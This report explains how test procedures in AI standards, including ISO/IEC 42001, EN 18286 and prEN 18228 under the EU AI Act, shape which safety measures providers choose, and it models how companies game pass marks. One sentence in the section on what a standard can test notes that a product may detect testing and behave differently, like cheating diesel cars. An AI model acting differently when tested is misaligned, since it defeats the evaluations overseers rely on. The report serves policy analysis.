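# How test procedures in AI technical standards shape the safety measures developers choose

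## How a test procedure can decide which fix a company buys

A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets requirements for a product or a method for measuring it. Standards cover screw threads, plug shapes and lawnmower noise, for example. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a manufacturer may still need to follow them to sell its products, since few people will buy a plug that doesn't fit their sockets.

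AI needs standards partly because AI laws use broad words. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A robust system keeps working when its inputs are odd or hostile. Engineers can't measure "appropriate", so someone has to turn it into something a company can check and write down, often a test.

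A test procedure is a set of written instructions that specify what to test, which cases and conditions to use, who does the testing and how to score the outcome. The result a product has to reach is the pass mark, called the "acceptance criterion" in standards. A provider whose product falls short can retrain the model, filter its outputs, limit its use or warn its users. Such measures, called mitigations, differ enormously in price and in how much harm they prevent. A provider in a hurry will look first for the minimal compliant fix, which is the cheapest change that lets the product pass. Whether that fix protects anybody depends heavily on the test procedure.

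### Who writes AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 more in preparation, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. They cover subjects from basic vocabulary to the robustness of neural networks.

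In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which drafts the standards that support the AI Act. The committee can adopt an international standard unchanged, or write a new one where the international text does not fit the law. Experts join through their country's standards body.

Who those experts work for is disputed. In January 2025 Euronews (2025) reported a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Of JTC 21's 143 members, the group traced 54 to companies and 24 to consultancies, together 55%, and only 9% to civil society. In February 2026 the European Commission, replying to questions from the European Ombudsman, said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according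 to a questionnaire that the committee launched in March 2025. The counts could both be accurate, because the questionnaire concerned the working groups and some of its "independents" may be people whom the campaigners counted as consultants. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission also defended a large role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is reasonable, but it also means that companies help write the tests they will have to pass. Other groups take part too. ANEC, the European consumer association for standardisation, has experts in every working group, and a small-business association leads the group drafting the risk management standard. But the Commission lists the cost of participation and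 the length of the process among the difficulties such organisations face.

### From a word in a law to a presumption

Since 1985, EU product law has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act sets requirements such as appropriate robustness. The Commission then formally asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the check, by the provider or an outside body, that a product meets the requirements). JTC 21 writes a draft, and outsiders can comment on it during a public enquiry. Once the standards bodies have finished, the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

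A harmonised standard is a European standard that standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Citation in the Journal gives it legal force. Authorities must then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the law, which lawyers call the presumption of conformity. In its public guide to AI standards, the Commission describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof, so the authority now has to show that the system does not comply. In its standardisation request, the Commission limits the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and only to the extent that the standard covers them. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles.

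Providers may ignore the standards and prove compliance some other way, but few will want to make that legal argument. Certain EU safety laws also let a manufacturer avoid the cost of an outside inspection if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can skip the inspection only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

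This gives unusual influence to whoever chooses the test procedure, which is mostly JTC 21. Seven European Commission officials attend its meetings as observers, but they don't vote or help with the drafting. The Commission accepts that it has a duty to monitor the work in detail, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in a 2016 case, *James Elliott Construction*. But it says it has no power over a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. Its main power is to refuse to cite the finished standard. Member states and the European Parliament can object after citation. If the standards prove unsatisfactory, the Commission may write its own "common specifications", but as of February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

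### The current dates

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline with updates to October 2026. On 14 October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first AI standard to take effect through citation in the Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The rest were still in development.

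The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing the delay in standards as one of the reasons. Most stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as surgical robots, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

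Under the same regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. For some providers, the cheapest option under the Act will therefore be to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, even where it needs a safety improvement.

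### A closed drafting room

There is little public information about why a draft contains a particular test. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and participants may not reveal who said what, or who the speakers work for, without consent. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents made public.

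In a 2024 judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. But in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

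In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman issued its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). It found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews standards in substance before approving them. It also made a series of suggestions, publicised on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), asking the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to draft more openly. The Commission can decline. If it does, outsiders will continue to see a proposed pass mark at the public enquiry without the discussion that produced it. That discussion would probably show whether a committee chose the mark because it prevents harm or because existing products could already reach it.

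### What a standard can test

Standards can cover four different things: how an organisation works, what its documents contain, how its product is designed, and how the product performs. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, could be assessed on any of them.

Under a management-system standard, an auditor examines the company's process, checking whether it has a routine for finding and correcting errors and whether staff follow it. The cheapest way to satisfy such a standard is to write the routine down and keep the records in order, which may or may not improve the software. A check on documents is narrower still. The AI Act requires a provider to keep technical documentation with a minimum list of contents, and an assessor can compare the file with the list without running the program.

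Design requirements concern features of the product itself, such as whether the software keeps a log or lets a recruiter overrule its ranking. An override button costs little to add and an inspector can see it, but recruiters may not use it when they are busy.

Only a performance test measures what the software does, such as how often it rejects a qualified applicant or how far the ranking moves when someone changes the applicant's name. Such a test can show that a mitigation had an effect. It can also give a company a number to aim at, which creates problems of its own.

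The European Commission leans toward requirements on design and performance. Its review checklist for harmonised standards includes a criterion that requirements should concern the design and properties of products, not the competence or resources of the company that makes them. Other criteria require reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. These demands are sensible because two assessors should not reach opposite verdicts on the same system. However, the easiest way to make a test reproducible is to publish a fixed set of cases, which a provider can rehearse. A committee could instead specify a method for drawing new cases for each run, but that takes more work and scores vary slightly between runs.

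After a committee settles on a performance test, it still has most of its decisions to make. If the test is meant to show that the CV sorter is robust, the committee must choose the cases, perhaps 500 CVs from a few industries or from many. It must also choose the conditions, which might be clean files in English or might include bad scans and misspellings. The metric could be average accuracy or accuracy for the worst-served group. Average accuracy can look excellent even when the software fails nearly everyone over sixty. The committee must also decide where to set the pass mark, since every product on the market might pass at 90% and none at 99%.

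The last two choices, who runs the test and which sample is tested, can also affect the result. The tester may be the provider, which has an interest in the result, or an independent test house. The sample is the particular item tested. For a car, it is one vehicle off the production line, ideally one the manufacturer did not pick. For AI, it is a version of the software, which a lab (a company that develops AI models) may replace a month later. A product may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as the software in some diesel cars did during emissions tests. Predictable test cases and conditions make this test detection easier.

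### The incentive as a small model

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is economists' standard account of what happens when an employer rewards only the part of a job it can measure. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a bonus for the measured task reduces the effort spent on the rest. In their well-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores drills for the test at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking.

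A company facing a safety test is in a similar position, and a few lines of algebra capture it. The company can buy several fixes. One unit of fix $i$ adds $s_i$ points to the test score, cuts harm by $h_i$ and costs $c_i$. If the company buys $x_i$ units of each fix and needs at least $T$ points, it solves

$$\min \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i x_i \ge T.$$

The harm reduction $h_i$ does not appear in the problem. The company spends everything on the fix with the most points per unit of cost, $s_i/c_i$, because money spent on any other fix would buy fewer points.

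In this example, the pass mark is 6 points. Each unit of a filter tuned to the test adds 3 points, cuts harm by 0.5 and costs 1. Each unit of retraining the model adds 2 points, cuts harm by 4 and costs 4. The filter therefore adds 3 points per unit of cost, while retraining adds 0.5. The table shows the results for both fixes, first under this test and then under an ideal test in which the score equals the harm reduction.

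| Test and fix | Points per unit | Units needed to pass | Total cost | Total harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual test, filter | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Actual test, retraining | 2 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Ideal test, filter | 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Ideal test, retraining | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

Under the actual test, the company buys the filter, which passes at a cost of 2 and cuts harm by 1. Retraining would have cost 12 and cut harm by 12. Under the ideal test, the same company with the same motives chooses retraining, because it passes at a cost of 6 and the filter would cost 12. Harm then falls by 6.

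Even under the ideal test, the company reduces risk by only 6, because it stops when it passes. The pass mark therefore determines the residual risk, which is the risk left at that point. Raising the pass mark is not enough to fix a bad test. In this example, getting a reduction of 6 from the filter would require a pass mark of 36 and cost the company 12, twice what retraining costs under the ideal test for the same protection.

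This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. It is often paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Before anyone imposes a pass mark, a high score may be a fair sign of safety, because the companies that score well are the careful ones. Afterwards, companies can raise their scores directly, and a high score no longer distinguishes a careful company from one with a good filter. Improving a test result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure is called gaming, and a company can do it without cheating, as the one in the example does.

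In the model, every unit of a fix is equally effective, but in practice a second filter usually catches less than the first. The model also leaves out liability, reputation and staff who care about safety, all of which might push a company toward the better fix.

Suppose the company also expects to pay $L$ in liability for each unit of harm it could have prevented and did not. After subtracting the liability payments each fix avoids, passing the test costs $2 - L$ with the filter and $12 - 12L$ with retraining. Retraining becomes cheaper once $L$ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. At $L = 1$, the avoided payments cover the full cost of retraining even if there is no test. So in this example, liability corrects for a bad test only when it is almost high enough to justify retraining without one. Liability is also not wholly separate from the test, since the European Commission presents a reduced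 risk of legal challenge as one of the benefits of following harmonised standards.

Reputation works best where customers can see the harm and trace it to the product, but often they cannot. The European Commission notes that it may be hard to tell whether an AI system has put someone at an unfair disadvantage in a hiring decision. The customer in that case is the employer, who may never learn which applicants the software wrongly turned away.

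Staff who care about safety may persuade a company to spend more than the minimum, and a test can then make its product less safe. If a company's engineers have a safety budget of 4 and face no test, they buy one unit of retraining and cut harm by 4. Suppose a regulator then introduces the test with its pass mark of 6, and the budget stays the same. The best the engineers can now do is buy 1.6 units of the filter and 0.6 of retraining, which just passes but cuts harm by only 3.2. In Holmström and Milgrom's setting, an employer can sometimes do better by paying a flat wage with no bonus, and the equivalent here is to have no test. That conclusion holds only for companies that would spend enough on safety without one. A company that would otherwise have spent nothing still buys two units of filter to pass the test, and cuts harm by 1.

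## ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation, not the model

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is the main management-system standard for AI. Organisations of any size that develop, sell or use AI can apply it. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows the standard, and the company can then show the certificate to customers. The auditor assesses how the company manages its AI, so a company can pass without anyone outside it measuring how well its model works.

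### What the standard requires

The company first decides which of its teams and AI systems the management system will cover, and writes the scope down. Its top managers issue an AI policy, which must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the management system continually. Staff then assess the risks and choose how to treat them. They also carry out an impact assessment, a documented process for identifying and addressing effects on individuals, groups and society.

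To treat the risks, the company picks "controls", which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine objectives, according to the compliance vendor RiskProfs. The company may leave some out or add its own, provided it explains its choices in a "statement of applicability". Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A note to the standard's definition of a control says that controls may not always have the intended effect, so the company must plan how to evaluate whether its measures work.

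ISO/IEC 42001 covers testing in control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the intended use. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4*, a guide from a compliance-software vendor, says the control requires a company to document the procedures and specify how and when staff will use them. Ami Mohandas, writing for the network Women in CyberSecurity, includes evaluation criteria among the things to document, but the company writes those criteria itself. The University of Edinburgh's lecture *Implementation of 42001* notes that the life-cycle controls "leave many details undefined" and that the accompanying guidance consists mostly of "should" statements. A company that wants help choosing test techniques can buy a separate document, ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025).

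Clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the company to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The company must consider the law and the needs of interested parties, but it determines which of those parties' requirements the management system will address. One maker of CV-sorting software could accept a ten-percentage-point gap between the shares of men and women the software recommends for interview, and a rival could allow only two points. Both companies could be certified if both gaps were legal.

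Once the management system is running, the company must monitor it, audit it internally and have top managers review the results. When something fails to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity"), the company must correct it and deal with the cause.

### A certification audit, step by step

To get a certificate, the maker of a CV sorter would first agree the scope with a certification body, the firm that will send the auditors. The scope could be the whole company or only the team that builds the sorter. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a single department can qualify. It says a new firm that is not yet fully operating can also qualify if it can show that suitable procedures and policies are in place. Choosing a narrow scope is one of the simplest ways to make the audit easier, because the auditors do not examine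 anything outside it.

The first stage is mostly a document review. The auditors read the policy, the risk and impact assessments, the statement of applicability and the internal audit results, then decide whether the company is ready for the second stage.

In the second stage, the auditors visit the company, in person or remotely, to see whether staff do what the documents describe. They interview people and inspect a sample of the records, because they can't read everything. If the company released twelve versions of the sorter last year, they might pick three and ask for the test plan, the results and the name of whoever approved each release.

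If those files show that the plan called for a test on applicants over sixty and nobody ran it, the auditors have found a nonconformity. If staff ran the test and the sorter missed the company's own target, the auditors will ask what happened next, and a manager's documented decision to accept the shortfall may satisfy them. If the plan never mentioned older applicants, the auditors can question the risk assessment that left them out. The standard sets no limit on how often the software may wrongly reject older applicants.

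Auditors normally grade nonconformities as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, and the company must fix it before getting the certificate. For a minor one, a credible plan to fix it is usually enough. A company that skipped a test required by its own procedure can either start running the test or rewrite the procedure to drop the requirement, and the rewrite may be easier. A good auditor would object if the rewrite left a known risk untreated, but would need to know enough about hiring software to notice.

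Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* explains that the certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere runs from October 2025 to October 2028. Its scope includes AI agents, the company's own models and models from other suppliers, but A-LIGN, the certification body, warns that the certificate shall "in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality management, under the older standard ISO 9001, carries a similar disclaimer. EY CertifyPoint gives no assurance about the organisation's performance because the assessment relies on samples.

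Some auditors test the product as well as reviewing documents. The accounting firm EY reports that its teams "evaluated and tested" features of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, before it gained certification in March 2025. Such testing can confirm that a safeguard exists and works as the company described, but not that the product is safe enough under ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard doesn't define how safe a product must be.

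### The rules for certification bodies

Companies choose and pay their own certification bodies, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. In July 2025, ISO/IEC published rules for these bodies in *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006). The rules add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

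The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, from January 2025, bars a certification body from advising its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. The body also may not carry out a client's internal audit, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. These rules protect the auditor's independence, but they also leave the choice of mitigation to the client. For example, an auditor who finds the CV company's testing insufficient cannot tell it to retrain the model instead of adding a filter.

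The draft also requires a certification body's auditors to know AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business, though this knowledge can be spread across a team. Auditors who know both language models and recruitment are more likely to ask why a test plan omits older applicants, so this requirement could improve the mitigations companies choose.

Other provisions link the audit less closely to harm. The annex on audit time starts from the number of people who work on the AI life cycle and then applies adjustments, so a small team with a widely used model could get a short audit unless the adjustments lengthen it. Certification bodies must hold insurance or an equivalent in proportion to their clients' turnover, but a note specifies that this covers damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

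The draft also allows a product-certification scheme to use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests. This saves money and does no harm if the scheme still tests the product. But if an assessor accepts the certificate in place of a performance test, the assessor is treating a check on the company's routines as evidence about its model.

### Which labs hold the certificate

Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier labs to get one. The certificate came from Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American organisation that checks certifiers. Anthropic's help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page gives a broad scope, covering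 the company's "consumer and business AI products and models" in its role as producer and provider.

Google's certificate covers Google Cloud's platform, the Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as covered, and has a further certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. According to AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, Amazon's certificate covers its AI management process for a list of cloud services, and customers do not become certified by using them. IBM obtained a certificate for the management system behind its Granite models, and the Canadian lab Cohere (2025) announced its own in June 2025.

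None of these companies names a mitigation that it adopted because of the audit. Anthropic comes closest to describing what the certificate covers, listing testing and monitoring, transparency measures and assigned responsibilities. But it presents the certificate as building on existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models. Microsoft reported changes between its 2025 and 2026 audits, including a more rigorous risk assessment and a wider scope, according to the technology news site Neowin. Neowin does not attribute these changes to the auditors.

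The audits may still have had an effect. A company may fix a problem while preparing for its audit, or prefer not to advertise what the auditor found. But outsiders cannot credit the certificate with a safety improvement that nobody has described. A clean result is also hard to interpret. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* reports that Copilot's surveillance audit in March 2026 recorded no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. Microsoft's system may be excellent, or the requirements may be easy for a large company to meet.

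### What older certificates achieved

The evidence is better for two older management-system standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management. Companies have used them for decades, so researchers have been able to compare certified organisations with uncertified ones.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared outcomes at nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not, perhaps because mostly minor injuries became rarer. ISO 9001 concerns the quality of what a company sells, so any gain in workplace safety would be a side benefit. Matching cannot rule out that the adopters were already better managed in ways the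 data did not capture.

*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (2005), by Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak, found that American manufacturing facilities were more likely to certify to ISO 14001 when their buyers were far away or foreign and so could not easily see how they operated. The certificate showed buyers that a facility had an environmental management system, but it was not a reliable sign that the facility was already cleaner than its competitors.

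Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) surveyed American facilities certified to ISO 14001 about how thoroughly they had put the standard into practice, and related the answers to environmental performance. Facilities that implemented it well performed better than those that implemented it weakly, although both groups had passed an outside audit. The weak implementers had done enough to satisfy the auditor but changed little in their daily work.

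These findings suggest that certification helps most at companies whose staff use the procedures every day, and that audits are poor at identifying those companies. The same could easily happen with AI. Business customers cannot inspect a lab's training or testing, much as a distant buyer cannot inspect a factory, so a lab has a commercial reason to get the certificate whether or not it changes its practices. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes ISO certification as a "globally recognized commercial credential".

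The comparison has limits. American law requires many factories to report their toxic releases every year, so researchers can check whether certified factories pollute less. AI companies publish no comparable count of unfair rejections or dangerous answers, so it would be harder to detect companies that adopt the standard only symbolically. The benefits may also differ, because a factory's routine for maintaining valves acts directly on a source of pollution, while a lab's routine for reviewing test results helps only if the tests reveal the failures that matter.

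### Why the AI Act has a different standard

ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but it is not a harmonised one. CEN, one of the two bodies developing the AI Act standards, approved the text without changes in March 2026. The European edition lacks the annex that links a harmonised standard's clauses to the law. A company that follows the standard therefore gets no presumption that its high-risk systems comply with the AI Act.

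ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and the company manages it in pursuit of its own objectives. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard, a company could record discrimination by its CV sorter as a small risk to its reputation and decide to tolerate it. The impact assessment should make the company consider the rejected applicants, but the company still decides, by its own criteria, how much their interests count. The AI Act also applies to each individual system, while, as the AIQI Consortium points out, ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on organisational practices.

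JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. Its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An annex matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so certified companies should be able to reuse some of their procedures. Bologa expects companies to adopt both the ISO and the European standards, and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

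### The case for process standards

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that AI changes faster than committees can write tests. Copilot ran only on OpenAI's models in 2025 and by 2026 also offered Anthropic's Claude, according to Neowin. A fixed set of test questions for the first version might have been useless for the second, but a requirement to assess the risks of a new model applied to both. Oracle, which helped develop the standard and holds certificates, similarly argues that a "repeatable management system" can keep pace with technology and regulation.

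Good records also make later tests possible. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) studied how certification works in practice by rebuilding an AI system that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an art installation. They assessed it with a catalogue of detailed questions about a system's technical properties from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. At first they could not properly assess fairness because the data contained too little information about people's race and age. They adapted the training and test data to include this information, improved the model and assessed it again.

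The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the two of its six dimensions that Autischer and colleagues examined. They found that the process led to technical improvements and useful documentation, and that technical testing exposed reliability problems that a review of documents alone could miss. They built and assessed the system themselves, so the study is weak evidence of how a company would behave with a sale at stake. It does suggest that records and performance tests work best together.

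Even when a management system makes a real fix easier to carry out, a badly designed performance test can still make a poor fix the cheaper choice. In the earlier example of the filter and retraining, good records could make retraining cheaper, because engineers would already know which data were missing and which groups the model served badly. But even if records halved the cost of retraining, the filter would still earn three times as many points for the money. A company aiming only to pass would choose retraining only if its cost fell from 4 per unit to below 0.67.

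## The European quality and risk management standards: the provider writes the test

Two of JTC 21's standards deal with testing more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of high-risk providers. prEN 18228, which is still a draft, covers risk management and is meant to support Article 9. Under the public drafts of both, a provider must test its system and judge the results against limits it sets itself.

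### Testing under EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, as Digital Policy Alert records. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a clearer way to show compliance with the Act, especially Article 17. Following the standard does not show that a particular system is accurate or safe. The Act's requirements on risk and accuracy are in other articles, which other standards will cover.

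The fullest public version is the October 2025 draft, which CEN-CENELEC submitted for public enquiry. Under this draft, the provider identifies the legal requirements that apply and translates them into explicit, verifiable features. For example, a company that makes software for marking suspected fractures on medical scans could translate "appropriate accuracy" into "finds at least 90% of fractures".

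The company then writes a test plan, which must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The plan must suit the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse the company has identified. It must also follow best practice and set out the test conditions so that the tests can be reproduced. The company must validate the detector before it goes on sale, and it decides how often to repeat the validation.

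The draft's clause on testing sets no minimum for the limits or the number of cases. It also does not require an outsider to choose the cases or keep them secret from the developers. Reproducibility is a weaker safeguard than it may sound, because it only means that a second tester would get the same result from the same cases. A test on images from one well-equipped hospital could be reproducible but reveal little about performance at other hospitals.

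Under these standards the company sets its own pass mark, whereas the earlier cost model assumed that someone else set it. The cheapest choice is a mark the product already reaches, because the company then needs no mitigation. The only limit is that an auditor, a regulator or a court must accept the mark as reasonable, so the company pays for a mitigation only if its product scores below the lowest mark they would accept.

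Some requirements are hard to express as a number, which explains why the draft allows "other" measures. To check its controls on fundamental-rights risks, a provider can consult the people affected, test in real-world conditions or bring in independent experts. In one example in the draft, consulting workers and their representatives is "essential" when developing AI that recruits or manages workers. But the rule it illustrates only says that the provider "should consider" consultation. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a provider can consider consultation, decide against it and still comply.

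It isn't publicly known whether the published standard keeps the wording on numerical limits. The final text is for sale, and the free sample on iTeh's sales page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still shows the October 2025 draft. A July 2026 slide deck from BSI, the British standards and certification body, refers to clauses 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7 (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*). None of these clauses exist in the October draft, so the committee must have reorganised some of the text. The deck also lists verification and validation of each system among the things that EN 18286 adds to ISO/IEC 42001, so the duty to test has very probably survived, though its wording may have changed.

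The BSI slides also describe an outside check on lenient tests. A notified body is an organisation that a government has approved to assess products. If it is not satisfied with a provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. A fracture detector will normally face this check, because EU medical-device law already sends most such software to a notified body. A CV sorter will not. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment alone. (A later slide, which promotes BSI's own testing service, states that every provider of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. That is wrong.)

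### The 2025 shortcut and the 1,288 comments

A European standard normally goes through two votes. National standards bodies comment and vote during the public enquiry, the committee revises the text in response to the comments, and the national bodies then hold a Formal Vote on it. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this process for the AI Act standards, which were already late.

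CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* reports that the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the enquiry. The boards also allowed direct publication without a Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In that case, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

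This meant a weak testing clause could have survived even if, for example, a hospital association had spotted it during the enquiry and proposed better wording. If the draft won its vote, the Commission could have cited the standard with the weak clause in it, and providers could have relied on that clause until a new version came out. CEN-CENELEC did promise to start on the next version immediately after publication, and the enquiry remained open to everyone.

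EN 18286 avoided this problem because the draft failed its first vote. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft had too little support both by number of national members and by population-weighted vote, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed responses, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider those responses. The revised text then went to a Formal Vote, which iTeh lists as closing on 11 June. A narrow win in the first vote would have been worse than defeat for anyone who had proposed a change. ETUC does not report how many of the comments changed the text.

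The shortcut may still matter for prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* lists the public enquiry as closing at the end of July 2026, while DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a German enquiry from 11 September to 11 November. If the vote is positive and the boards' decision still applies, JTC 21 could publish the standard without resolving the comments.

### From hazard to residual risk

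CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This sentence comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, and much of the draft's structure follows that standard too. The contents list, the scope and many of the definitions are free to read, but the detailed clauses are in the paid text, which DIN sells from €173.40.

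Managers at the company that makes the fracture detector would first set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The company would then use that policy to set criteria for each residual risk and for all of them together. It might accept a detector that misses one fracture in ten, for example, because a radiologist also reads every scan.

The company then looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Poor performance on grainy images is one. It becomes a hazardous situation when a doctor relies on the software to read such an image, and the harm is an untreated fracture. The company has to consider both the software's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse.

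The next step is to estimate the risk, which the draft defines as a combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose the detector misses 95 of every 1,000 fractures, radiologists also overlook 20% of those, and 10% of the fractures that both miss cause lasting damage. The estimate is then

$$95 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 1.9$$

cases of lasting damage per 1,000 fractures. The first number can come from a test. The other two depend on how doctors work and what happens to patients later, so the company may have to rely on published studies or its own judgement. If it assumes that radiologists overlook 10% instead of 20%, the estimated risk halves without any change to the detector. The company compares the estimate with its criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

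The draft also has a separate clause on testing, which ISO 14971 does not. The company writes a test plan covering what it wants to find out, how and when, and puts the plan in its risk management file. Some tests can take place in real-world conditions, such as a working hospital. This clause supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. Setting the threshold first prevents a company from seeing a score of 88% and then deciding that 88% was the target, but a company that already knows roughly how its product performs can still choose a threshold just below that level.

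If the risk is too high, the company applies risk controls in a set order and checks that it has implemented them. It evaluates each residual risk, then the overall residual risk. After the product goes on sale, the company collects information from its use and acts on what it learns.

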